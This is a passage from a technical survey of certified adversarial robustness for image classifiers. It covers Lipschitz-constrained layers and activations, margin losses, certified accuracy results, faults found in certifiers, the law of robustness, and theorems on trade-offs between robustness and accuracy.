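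Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves all lengths only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and perhaps changes its sign. The theorem is true when the filter is less than about half as wide as the image. To preserve length, a filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself, but if a filter this small has several non-zero entries, some shift makes exactly one pair of them overlap, so the two copies aren't perpendicular. The theorem is false for filters as wide as the image. For example, on a row of four pixels, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length. This exception doesn't affect the small filters that networks use.

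Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels also reduced accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

### Activations that preserve the gradient

Orthogonal weights don't help much if the activation function discards part of the signal. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope is zero for negative inputs, so it shrinks the gradient whenever some inputs are negative.

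Limiting each layer's norm to 1 can give a ReLU network smaller slopes than its Lipschitz bound allows. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two linear layers, (1, −1) and (1, 1), each have norm √2. Dividing both by √2 to satisfy the constraint changes the output to |x|/2. The bound is 1 but the slope is now 1/2 or −1/2, so certificates from this function are half as large as they could be.

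The MaxMin activation, a special case of GroupSort, solves the problem by sorting its inputs in pairs, with the larger one first. With the same first layer, the pair (x, −x)/√2 becomes (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer (1, −1)/√2 gives |x|. Sorting rearranges the entries of a vector without changing their values, so it preserves the norm of both the vector and the gradient.

LipNeXt uses an even simpler activation, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of only half the channels, it would be equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after it, because the larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2 and the smaller is (a + b − |a − b|)/2. On CIFAR-10, the three-quarters version had 0.5 points more certified accuracy than MaxMin at a radius of 36/255.

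Residual layers, which add their input to their output, can solve this problem while keeping ReLU. In one dimension with θ = 1 and b = 0, the CPL layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. In general, the layer's Jacobian is the identity minus a matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so its own eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

Brau and colleagues report proofs that both approaches can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Anil and colleagues proved this for GroupSort networks in 2019, and Murari and colleagues for residual ReLU networks in 2025. The GroupSort result uses ℓ∞ norms and may not carry over to the ℓ2 norms in the certificate. Both proofs cover functions with a single output. It is still unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

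### Training for large margins

A network with L = 1 always gives valid certificates, but they may be close to zero. To certify an image at radius ε, its margin must exceed L√2·ε, and training can target this directly. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

$$\max\big(0,\;L\sqrt2\,\varepsilon-\text{margin}\big)$$

At ε = 36/255 and L = 1, a margin of 0.05 costs 0.15, and any margin above 0.2 costs nothing.

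A smoother version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and then applies cross-entropy. The offset is typically the required margin. The temperature controls how strongly training keeps increasing a margin that already exceeds the offset. For two classes and a margin 0.3 above the offset, the loss falls by 0.43 per unit of margin at t = 1 and by 0.05 at t = 0.1. A higher temperature favours larger certified radii but somewhat lowers clean accuracy.

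GloRo instead adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest class score plus L√2·ε. This score exceeds the predicted class's score exactly when the margin is too small for a certificate. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes therefore targets both accuracy and certification. EMMA, a later method that LipNeXt uses, adjusts the required margin to each image's closest competing class.

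Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz-bounded network cannot give every image a large margin, so training should not try to enlarge margins that are already large. Their logit annealing loss multiplies cross-entropy, with an offset and temperature as above, by a power of 1 − p, where p is the resulting probability of the correct class. With a power of 1, this halves the cross-entropy for an image with p = 0.5 and reduces it to a tenth for one with p = 0.9.

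They support the argument with a theorem in which low capacity forces a high margin loss. However, their upper limit on capacity is the average input length times L, divided by the target margin. A CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.5 has a length of at least 28, so with L = 1 and a target margin of 1 the theorem allows a loss of zero. The empirical evidence is stronger. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for ever larger margins, and 0.284 with logit annealing.

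### Certified accuracy

The table compares BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network of block reflectors, with LipNeXt and AOL. The last two columns give certified accuracy at two ℓ2 radii, and "extra data" means synthetic training images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AOL | 136M | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
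| CIFAR-10: BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10: BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10: LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100: BRONet | 68M | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100: LipNeXt | 256M | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
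| CIFAR-100: BRONet | 68M | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100: LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet: BRONet | 75M | No | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet: LipNeXt | 256M | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet: BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet: BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet: LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

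At about the same size, LipNeXt and BRONet are close on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, and LipNeXt is 3.4 points ahead at 108/255. Most of LipNeXt's larger gains come from larger networks, which its faster layers make practical. Its one-billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 graphics processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision, while LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format.

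A larger network can certify fewer images. Without extra training data, LipNeXt with 256M parameters has lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255 than the 64M version, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

LipNeXt reports a gain of 3 points over earlier work on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. Its lead is only half a point over BRONet trained with extra data, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt used no extra data on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

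At an ℓ2 radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet. LiResNet, an earlier network with regularised layers, has 18.8% and 14.2%. LiResNet has only 51 million parameters, so some of the eight-point gain in certified accuracy may also come from LipNeXt's larger size.

The choice of layer seems to matter less than data and network size. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same design, with the same loss and extra data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for block reflectors. The LOT network had only two main layers, because more would not fit in memory, while the block reflector network had twelve. Layers that were merely regularised reached 78.1%. Extra data made a larger difference, raising BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points.

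A radius of 1 is also a standard benchmark for randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over many copies with added Gaussian noise. This method relies on a Lipschitz bound. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives a given class. Applying the inverse normal cumulative distribution function to p gives a score with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two classes, the certified radius is 0.64.

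Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but it can only estimate the probabilities. Each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%.

### Attention

The standard attention layer of a transformer does not have a finite Lipschitz constant, which the certificate requires. Attention replaces each token, a vector representing part of the input, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so changing a token changes both the values being averaged and their weights.

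If three one-dimensional tokens have values 0, s and −s, and all the layer's own weights are 1, the first output is the average of the three values, each weighted in proportion to the exponential of its product with the first token. The slope of this output with respect to the first token is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The slope is bounded if the tokens are bounded, but no single bound holds for all inputs.

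Some replacements for dot-product attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. One uses the negative squared distance between tokens, but the bound on its constant grows with the length of the sequence. Another uses the cosine of the angle between tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how much a small Lipschitz bound can reduce accuracy. A transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. A larger one, with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, reached 21% on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The network's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but a bound that large gives no useful certificate.

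Enforcing the bounds also let the transformers train without layer normalisation and other common stabilising measures. Switching the optimiser from AdamW to Muon, whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, gave the same performance with a smaller Lipschitz bound.

### When certificates are wrong

The proof behind the certificate assumes exact numbers, but the program that computes it may contain bugs or use approximations. The radius is the margin divided by L√2, so underestimating L makes the radius too large, while overestimating L is safe. For example, Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, though some earlier work gave 1. Certificates based on 1 were valid but smaller than necessary.

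The power method's estimates approach a layer's norm from below, so they can make the certified radius too large. If the method underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by 10%, the product of the estimates is 35% of the true product, and the certified radius is nearly three times what the true norms would give. More iterations reduce the error but never guarantee an upper bound.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. It repeatedly squares WᵀW and takes the matching root of its Frobenius norm. For the earlier matrix with norm 2, the estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, starting with the Frobenius norm of W itself.

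Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable faults in GloRo's certifier:

- A bug made it compute constants that were far too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This left the network's answers unchanged, but the certifier now reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, nearly nine in ten.
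- When all the class scores were equal, the certifier accepted the answer as robust at any radius. The margin is then zero, so the correct radius is zero too. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent.
- For extremely small weights, rounding made the computed constant exactly zero, which implies an infinite radius.

An attacker could exploit the faults involving small weights by publishing a network that appears to have strong guarantees. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about code. The certifier computes the bounds once with exact fractions, then tests each output against them. It covers only dense ReLU networks, and its developers note that some floating-point problems remain.

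Numerical errors can also affect layers that are supposed to be exactly orthogonal. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iteration can lose orthogonality even with 64-bit numbers, for instance when the free weights start from a common random initialisation. LipNeXt has a related risk because its 16-bit training format rounds numbers by up to 0.4%. If rounding let each of 32 blocks stretch some vector by that much, the network's true Lipschitz constant could be 1.13 instead of 1. Computing upper bounds on the norms of the final matrices, at the precision used to run the network, would reveal an error in the weights, but a full guarantee would also need to cover rounding in the network's other calculations.

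## What the penalties do to smoothness

A Lipschitz-bounded network is smooth everywhere by construction. Adversarial training and gradient penalties act only at or near the training images, so the objective does not make the network smooth elsewhere. In the networks researchers have measured, these two methods produce strong smoothing around natural images but none at random points far from them.

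### Multi-step attacks and the Jacobian

One-step adversarial training penalises the gradient of the loss. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derived a counterpart for multi-step attacks, where the penalty applies to the Jacobian J of all the scores. Its operator norm is

$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

The operator norm of the network's Jacobian is the largest change in the scores, measured in the ℓq norm, that a perturbation of ℓp norm 1 would cause if the network were linear. For p = q = 2, it is the spectral norm, or largest singular value.

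One training method adds to the ordinary loss λ times the largest change an attacker can make to the scores, ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖. If all the allowed perturbations stay inside one of the small regions where a ReLU network is linear, the change in the scores is exactly Jδ, where J is the network's Jacobian at x. The penalty is then λε‖J‖, where ε is the maximum perturbation size and ‖J‖ is the operator norm. Unlike a penalty on the loss gradient, it doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

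PGD finds this maximum much as the power method finds a spectral norm. A forward pass multiplies the current perturbation by J, and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Roth and colleagues prove that the two algorithms coincide as PGD's step size tends to infinity, for p and q equal to 1, 2 or ∞.

The theorem assumes a tiny perturbation budget and an attack on the distance between scores, whereas most adversarial training attacks the cross-entropy loss. Roth and colleagues still use the theorem to explain why one-step training and input gradient penalties protect poorly against multi-step attacks. They argue that a single gradient is like one iteration of the power method and can be far from the direction that J stretches most.

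That argument applies to an attacker who wants to move the scores as far as possible in any direction. Raising cross-entropy means moving them in a particular direction, and the input gradient already gives the best first-order perturbation for that. Rodríguez-Muñoz et al. later came within five points of PGD training on ImageNet with a penalty on the loss gradient alone, so the claim is too strong.

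### Smoother near the data, unchanged elsewhere

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in four main ways:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with ten-step PGD
- a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image
- a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which limits the slope everywhere

They set the training budget to the smallest value at which attacks fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. They also tuned both penalties to give the same clean accuracy as PGD training, so a loss of accuracy cannot explain the differences in smoothness between these three networks.

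They then computed all the singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer's outputs, instead of the scores, at 200 test images and at attacked versions of them. PGD training and the Jacobian penalty both reduced the singular values considerably. The weight penalty hardly changed them, even with ten power-method steps per update instead of one. In every trained network, the attacks pointed mostly along the directions with the largest singular values.

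Robust accuracy followed the same pattern. PGD training and the Jacobian penalty gave equally robust networks, both here and with a larger residual network, while the weight penalty helped little. These tests used PGD attacks, mostly with ten steps, so a stronger attack might reveal a difference between PGD training and the Jacobian penalty.

The networks also became more linear around the data. Roth and colleagues perturbed test images in random and adversarial directions and compared the last hidden layer's outputs with their linear approximation. In the ordinary network, the approximation soon failed, and the Jacobian's largest singular value rose with the size of the perturbation. After PGD training or the Jacobian penalty, the outputs stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation budget used in training, even in adversarial directions. Because the Jacobian changes little from one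 linear region to the next, the two methods remain approximately equivalent for budgets that span many regions.

One experiment compared the penalties' effects near the data and far from it by adding noise to an input and counting the ReLU units that were active both with and without the noise. A larger share of such units means larger linear regions. Both penalties enlarged the regions around test images, but neither had any effect around points drawn uniformly from the input space.

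Almost all of the input space consists of points that look like random noise, so these networks may be as steep as ever over most of it. This matters little when an attacker starts from a natural image and can change it only slightly, but it does matter for certificates based on the global Lipschitz constant and for inputs unlike the training data, which get no protection.

Roth and colleagues see an advantage in not penalising changes away from the data. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. A global Lipschitz penalty discourages that sharp change, while data-weighted total variation barely penalises it.

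### The Lipschitz constant during ordinary training

A penalty has to counteract the effect of ordinary training on the slope. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked two bounds on the Lipschitz constant of networks trained without a smoothness penalty. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over the training images, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

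Both bounds grew during training, then levelled off. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, trained on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold. Cross-entropy could cause such growth, because larger scores keep reducing the loss, but the bounds also grew with a squared loss.

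Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models training as a continuous random process and derives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows without limit near convergence. Growth in the upper bound doesn't prove that the constant itself grows, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds matters.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true value near the data. For a classifier with two inputs, they could sample the whole domain densely. The steepest slope among a million points was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389.

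They could not do this for images, so they took the 1,000 ImageNet images where a ResNet-18 was steepest and evaluated it at a million mixtures of those images. The slopes at the mixtures were higher, but less than twice as high. Evaluating a CIFAR-10 network at adversarial examples also raised the lower bound only slightly.

This is good evidence about the Lipschitz constant around and between the images, which Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant. It is much weaker evidence about the global constant, because mixtures of 1,000 images cover only a tiny part of a 150,528-dimensional space.

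### Width and label noise

Training can also produce smoother networks without a penalty. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Both Lipschitz bounds rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training data, then fell as width increased further. The test loss rose and fell with them, a pattern known as double descent.

A network that can barely fit the data has no freedom in how to connect the training points. A wider one can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit. Khromov and Singh suggest that this built-in smoothing might explain why few practitioners use explicit Lipschitz penalties. But it doesn't make networks robust, since the large undefended ImageNet classifier had zero robust accuracy.

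Khromov and Singh also replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The network's slope increased as long as it could still fit the wrong labels, because neighbouring images now needed different outputs. Beyond some level of noise, the network could no longer memorise the labels and became flatter. If labels are pure noise, a network that cannot memorise them does best by giving the same output everywhere, which makes its Lipschitz constant zero. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

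A network can have a small Lipschitz constant because it fits the data smoothly or because it barely fits the data at all, and only its accuracy shows which is the case.

### What a Lipschitz penalty converges to

Finlay and colleagues proved what an ideal Lipschitz penalty would achieve with more and more data. Let uₙ be a function that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(u(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Lip}(u)$$

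over all functions on the input space, where ℓ is the loss. Let u^λ minimise the same objective with the average over n training points replaced by the average over the whole data distribution.

The theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth manifold of dimension m, a curved surface inside the much larger pixel space. As n grows, uₙ converges to u^λ everywhere on this manifold, with probability one. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, the average squared distance between uₙ and u^λ is at most a constant times

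$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/(m+2)}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The objective at uₙ is no higher than at u^λ, which keeps the Lipschitz constant of uₙ below a fixed limit for every n.
2. For all functions below that limit at once, the average over n random points is close to the average over the distribution, so uₙ nearly minimises the second objective too.
3. A strongly convex objective has only one minimiser on the manifold, and any function that nearly attains the minimum must be close to it.

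The exponent comes from the second step, and a rough calculation reproduces it. If the manifold is divided into cells of width h, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by about Lh within a cell. Each cell contains about nhᵐ data points, so its share of the sample differs from its true share by a relative error of about 1/√(nhᵐ). Setting h equal to this error gives h = n^(−1/(m+2)).

The bound shrinks extremely slowly in high dimensions. Finlay and colleagues note that a harder proof would improve the exponent of the second step to 1/m, but this doesn't change the picture much. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound requires multiplying the data by:

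| Manifold dimension m | With exponent 1/(m+2) | With exponent 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | 32 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 1.0 million |
| 40 | 4.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

For m = 20, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 50,000 images lowers the expression in the theorem only from 0.80 to 0.68. The constant multiplying this expression also grows as λ shrinks, so a weaker penalty gives a weaker bound. The theorem shows that the penalty leads to a definite function in the limit, but it doesn't explain why networks generalise from the finite datasets they are trained on.

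Finlay and colleagues stress that the rate doesn't depend on the number of layers, unlike some earlier bounds that grow exponentially with depth. The rate is independent of depth because the theorem doesn't involve a network. The theorem assumes that training finds the best of all possible functions, and leaves open whether a network of a given depth can represent that function or be trained to find it.

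Away from the manifold, uₙ need not converge and u^λ is not unique. Only the Lipschitz constant of u^λ is controlled there. Adversarial perturbations can easily leave the manifold, so the protection comes from controlling the Lipschitz constant, not from convergence.

However small λ is, the Lipschitz constant of uₙ is at most that of the smoothest function that fits every training label exactly. That function has zero loss, so its objective is λ times its Lipschitz constant, and uₙ, as the minimiser, cannot have a higher objective. For CIFAR-10, this limit is 0.364, well below the slopes of the 2018 networks, so those networks were far from the minimisers in the theorem.

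Real training violates the assumptions in several ways:

- The 2018 penalty covers the largest loss gradient in a batch instead of the true Lipschitz constant of the model.
- Ordinary cross-entropy is neither Lipschitz nor strongly convex. Finlay and colleagues propose a modified version that is both.
- Gradient descent on a network's weights has no guarantee of finding the minimum.
- Natural images may not lie on a single smooth manifold.
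- The proof treats the loss as a Lipschitz function of the input, which requires the true labels not to jump along the manifold. Gaps between the classes would be enough, but ambiguous images close those gaps.

### The law of robustness

The convergence theorem allows any function, but a real network has a limited number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that this limits how smoothly the network can fit noisy data.

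Suppose the labels are numbers between −1 and 1 and are partly random, so that even the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of σ². A model with a training error of σ² − τ, for some positive τ, must have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such model in a family with p parameters satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where n is the number of training points, d is the dimension of the input, and the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the square root is 3.9 for a network with 10 million parameters. It falls to 1 at 154 million parameters, which is n times d. Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, so a smooth fit takes about d times as many.

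The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. The probability of deviating from the average by at least t is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where L is the function's Lipschitz constant and c is a constant of the data distribution. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy this. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, a deviation of 0.1 has a probability below one in two million.

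The proof starts with a single function and random labels of 1 and −1. To fit them, the function must be near 1 on about half the points and near −1 on the other half. Isoperimetry makes this very unlikely, with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²) for all n points. If the family contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large:

$$\exp\!\left(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right)$$

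A family with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a finite set of N functions approximates them all, with log N roughly p. A good fit is therefore likely only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L is at least about √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart with high probability, so one can place a smooth bump of the right height at each. The resulting function fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d. Each bump needs d parameters for its position and one for its height, so the function has n(d + 1) parameters. To use fewer parameters, one can first project the data onto fewer dimensions, but this brings the points closer together and makes the bumps steeper.

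### Why total variation escapes the law

The law sets a lower bound on the steepest slope but not on the average slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Such a function is almost flat nearly everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training point. Its data-weighted total variation, which is its average slope over the data distribution, is therefore also tiny, even though an attacker could change its output at any training point with a small perturbation.

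This is the earlier example of a jump next to a data point, repeated n times in high dimensions. Adversarial training avoids the worst cases because it checks the whole neighbourhood of each training image, and a spike within the perturbation budget would fail that check.

### What the law says about real networks

The law's value of 3.9 for CIFAR-10 applies to inputs with a typical length of about 1. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 28, so in pixel units the value becomes 0.14. The closest pair of training images with different labels already requires a Lipschitz constant of 0.364, so the law adds no further constraint on this dataset at that network size.

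The factor τ/σ lowers the bound further. It is at most σ, since τ cannot exceed σ². If 1% of labels of 1 and −1 were flipped at random, σ would be about 0.2 and the value of 3.9 would fall to 0.8. Bubeck and Sellke need some noise in the labels because a small network might otherwise classify everything correctly and still be smooth. They also note that the law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

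*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with every constant written out, including a factor of 1/512 in front and a logarithm next to p. With c = 1, the guaranteed lower bound for the CIFAR-10 example is below 0.004 in the scaled units. These constants are not optimised, but they show that the law is useful for estimating how the slope scales with n, d and p, not its actual value.

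Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments in a discussion they call highly speculative. Mądry and his co-authors had trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST effectively has between 15 and 150 dimensions instead of 784, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. The usual rule of one parameter per training image would give 60,000.

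For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they take to be roughly 2,000, about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, 40 dimensions would give 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks. The comparison also equates a small Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 norm with high test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which the theorem doesn't establish.

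### Loopholes and refinements

The law of robustness requires parameters of moderate size, because otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could encode any function one might need. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits most of the labels fairly smoothly, though it needs a very unusual activation function.

A small network compressed from a large robust one is still subject to the law, because it has few parameters. Depth weakens the bound by at most a factor of the square root of the number of layers, and by almost nothing if the product of the layer norms stays moderate.

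*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, which nobody has verified for natural images. According to Peter's summary, the bound then becomes proportional to √(n/p), without the factor of d. For the CIFAR-10 example, this is 0.07 instead of 3.9. A second bound, proportional to n^(1/d), doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but 50,000^(1/3,072) is only 1.004, so most of the law's strength comes from isoperimetry.

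Peter keeps the original rate under a weaker form of isoperimetry, as long as the number of parameters is not too large compared with n. His version also covers models with K outputs, such as classifiers, although the bound on the usual Lipschitz constant can be √K times lower (about 3.2 times for ten classes). This factor disappears if the label noise doesn't depend on the input.

Peter also reviews recent work on the law. Shmalo (2026) proved the original conjecture, up to a logarithm, for two-layer networks with weights of any size and piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Von Berg and colleagues (2026) replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary, which is closer to what an attacker faces. They found that n, d and p also limit this distance, though at a different rate.

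A network needs at least the size given by the law to fit the data smoothly, but that size does not guarantee a smooth fit. Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied two simplified kinds of network that can be analysed exactly. The first, which trains only the last layer on top of random features, remained sensitive to small changes in its input however many parameters it had. The second, which approximates a network whose weights move only slightly during training, became as smooth as the law allows once p reached about nd, provided its activation function was symmetric around zero.

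## What the penalties do to accuracy

Most of the robust networks described so far misclassify more clean images than undefended networks do. On CIFAR-10, for example, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and his co-authors classified about 87% of clean images correctly, while their undefended network classified 95% correctly. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inherent in the task or whether better training methods and more data could remove it.

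### A bound on the training loss

Finlay and colleagues proved a simple bound for any penalty R that is never negative and is zero only for constant functions. Total variation and the Lipschitz constant both qualify. Let f⁰ minimise the training loss L alone, and let f^λ minimise L + λR. Then

$$L(f^\lambda)\le L(f^0)+\lambda R(f^0),\qquad R(f^\lambda)\le \frac{C}{\lambda}$$

where C is the training loss of the constant function that always outputs the average label. The proof takes two lines. Since f^λ minimises the sum L + λR, its sum is no higher than that of f⁰ or of the constant function. Dropping the penalty of f^λ from the first comparison gives the bound on the loss, and dropping its loss from the second gives the bound on the penalty.

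On CIFAR-10, the smoothest function that fits every training label exactly has a Lipschitz constant of 0.364. With a squared loss and a Lipschitz penalty, the training loss of f^λ is therefore at most 0.364λ. Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and nine 0s. A misclassified image has a squared error of at least 0.5, which is the error when the correct class and one wrong class get 0.5 each and the other classes get 0. So at most 7.3% of the training images are misclassified at λ = 0.1, and at most 0.7% at λ = 0.01.

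The constant function that outputs 0.1 for every class has a squared error of 0.9, so the Lipschitz constant of f^λ is at most 0.9/λ. At λ = 10 this bound is 0.09, a quarter of the Lipschitz constant needed to fit the labels exactly.

Finlay and colleagues point out that the bound covers only the training loss. Their example is a penalty equal to 1 for every non-constant function. It satisfies the bound, but it has no effect until λ is large enough that a constant function minimises the penalised loss, and then the classifier is useless. Like the earlier convergence theorem, the bound assumes that training finds the minimiser.

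A penalty can even raise accuracy on new images. Finlay and colleagues fitted a Lipschitz-regularised function to synthetic data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, and the function corrected the errors. A function needs a steep slope to fit a wrong label among correct ones, and the penalty on that slope can exceed the error removed by fitting the label. In their 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, they also found that one-step adversarial training with tiny perturbations lowered the clean error of the all-convolutional network from 6.0% to 5.3%, though the effect of larger perturbations is disputed.

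### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

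With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03y and cuts the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and, for any budget below 1, 95% robust accuracy.

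The average and the strong feature both give scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under ℓ∞ attacks, but the typical score is 0.03 for the average and 1 for the strong feature. The average would need 33 times the slope to match the strong feature's typical score. A smoothness penalty therefore favours the strong feature, although it is less accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. After the attack, an example of class +1 whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an unattacked example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so it can get the attacked example right only by getting the unattacked one wrong. In each class, the strong feature is correct for 95% of examples and wrong for 5%, so each point of clean error allows at most 95/5 = 19 points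 of robust accuracy. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the distribution itself. In the earlier, similar example of a pocket on a line, the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 had an ordinary risk of 0.7, although 0.5 was possible.

It is harder to establish how well the construction describes real images. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier on MNIST gives weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one does not. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also gave a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

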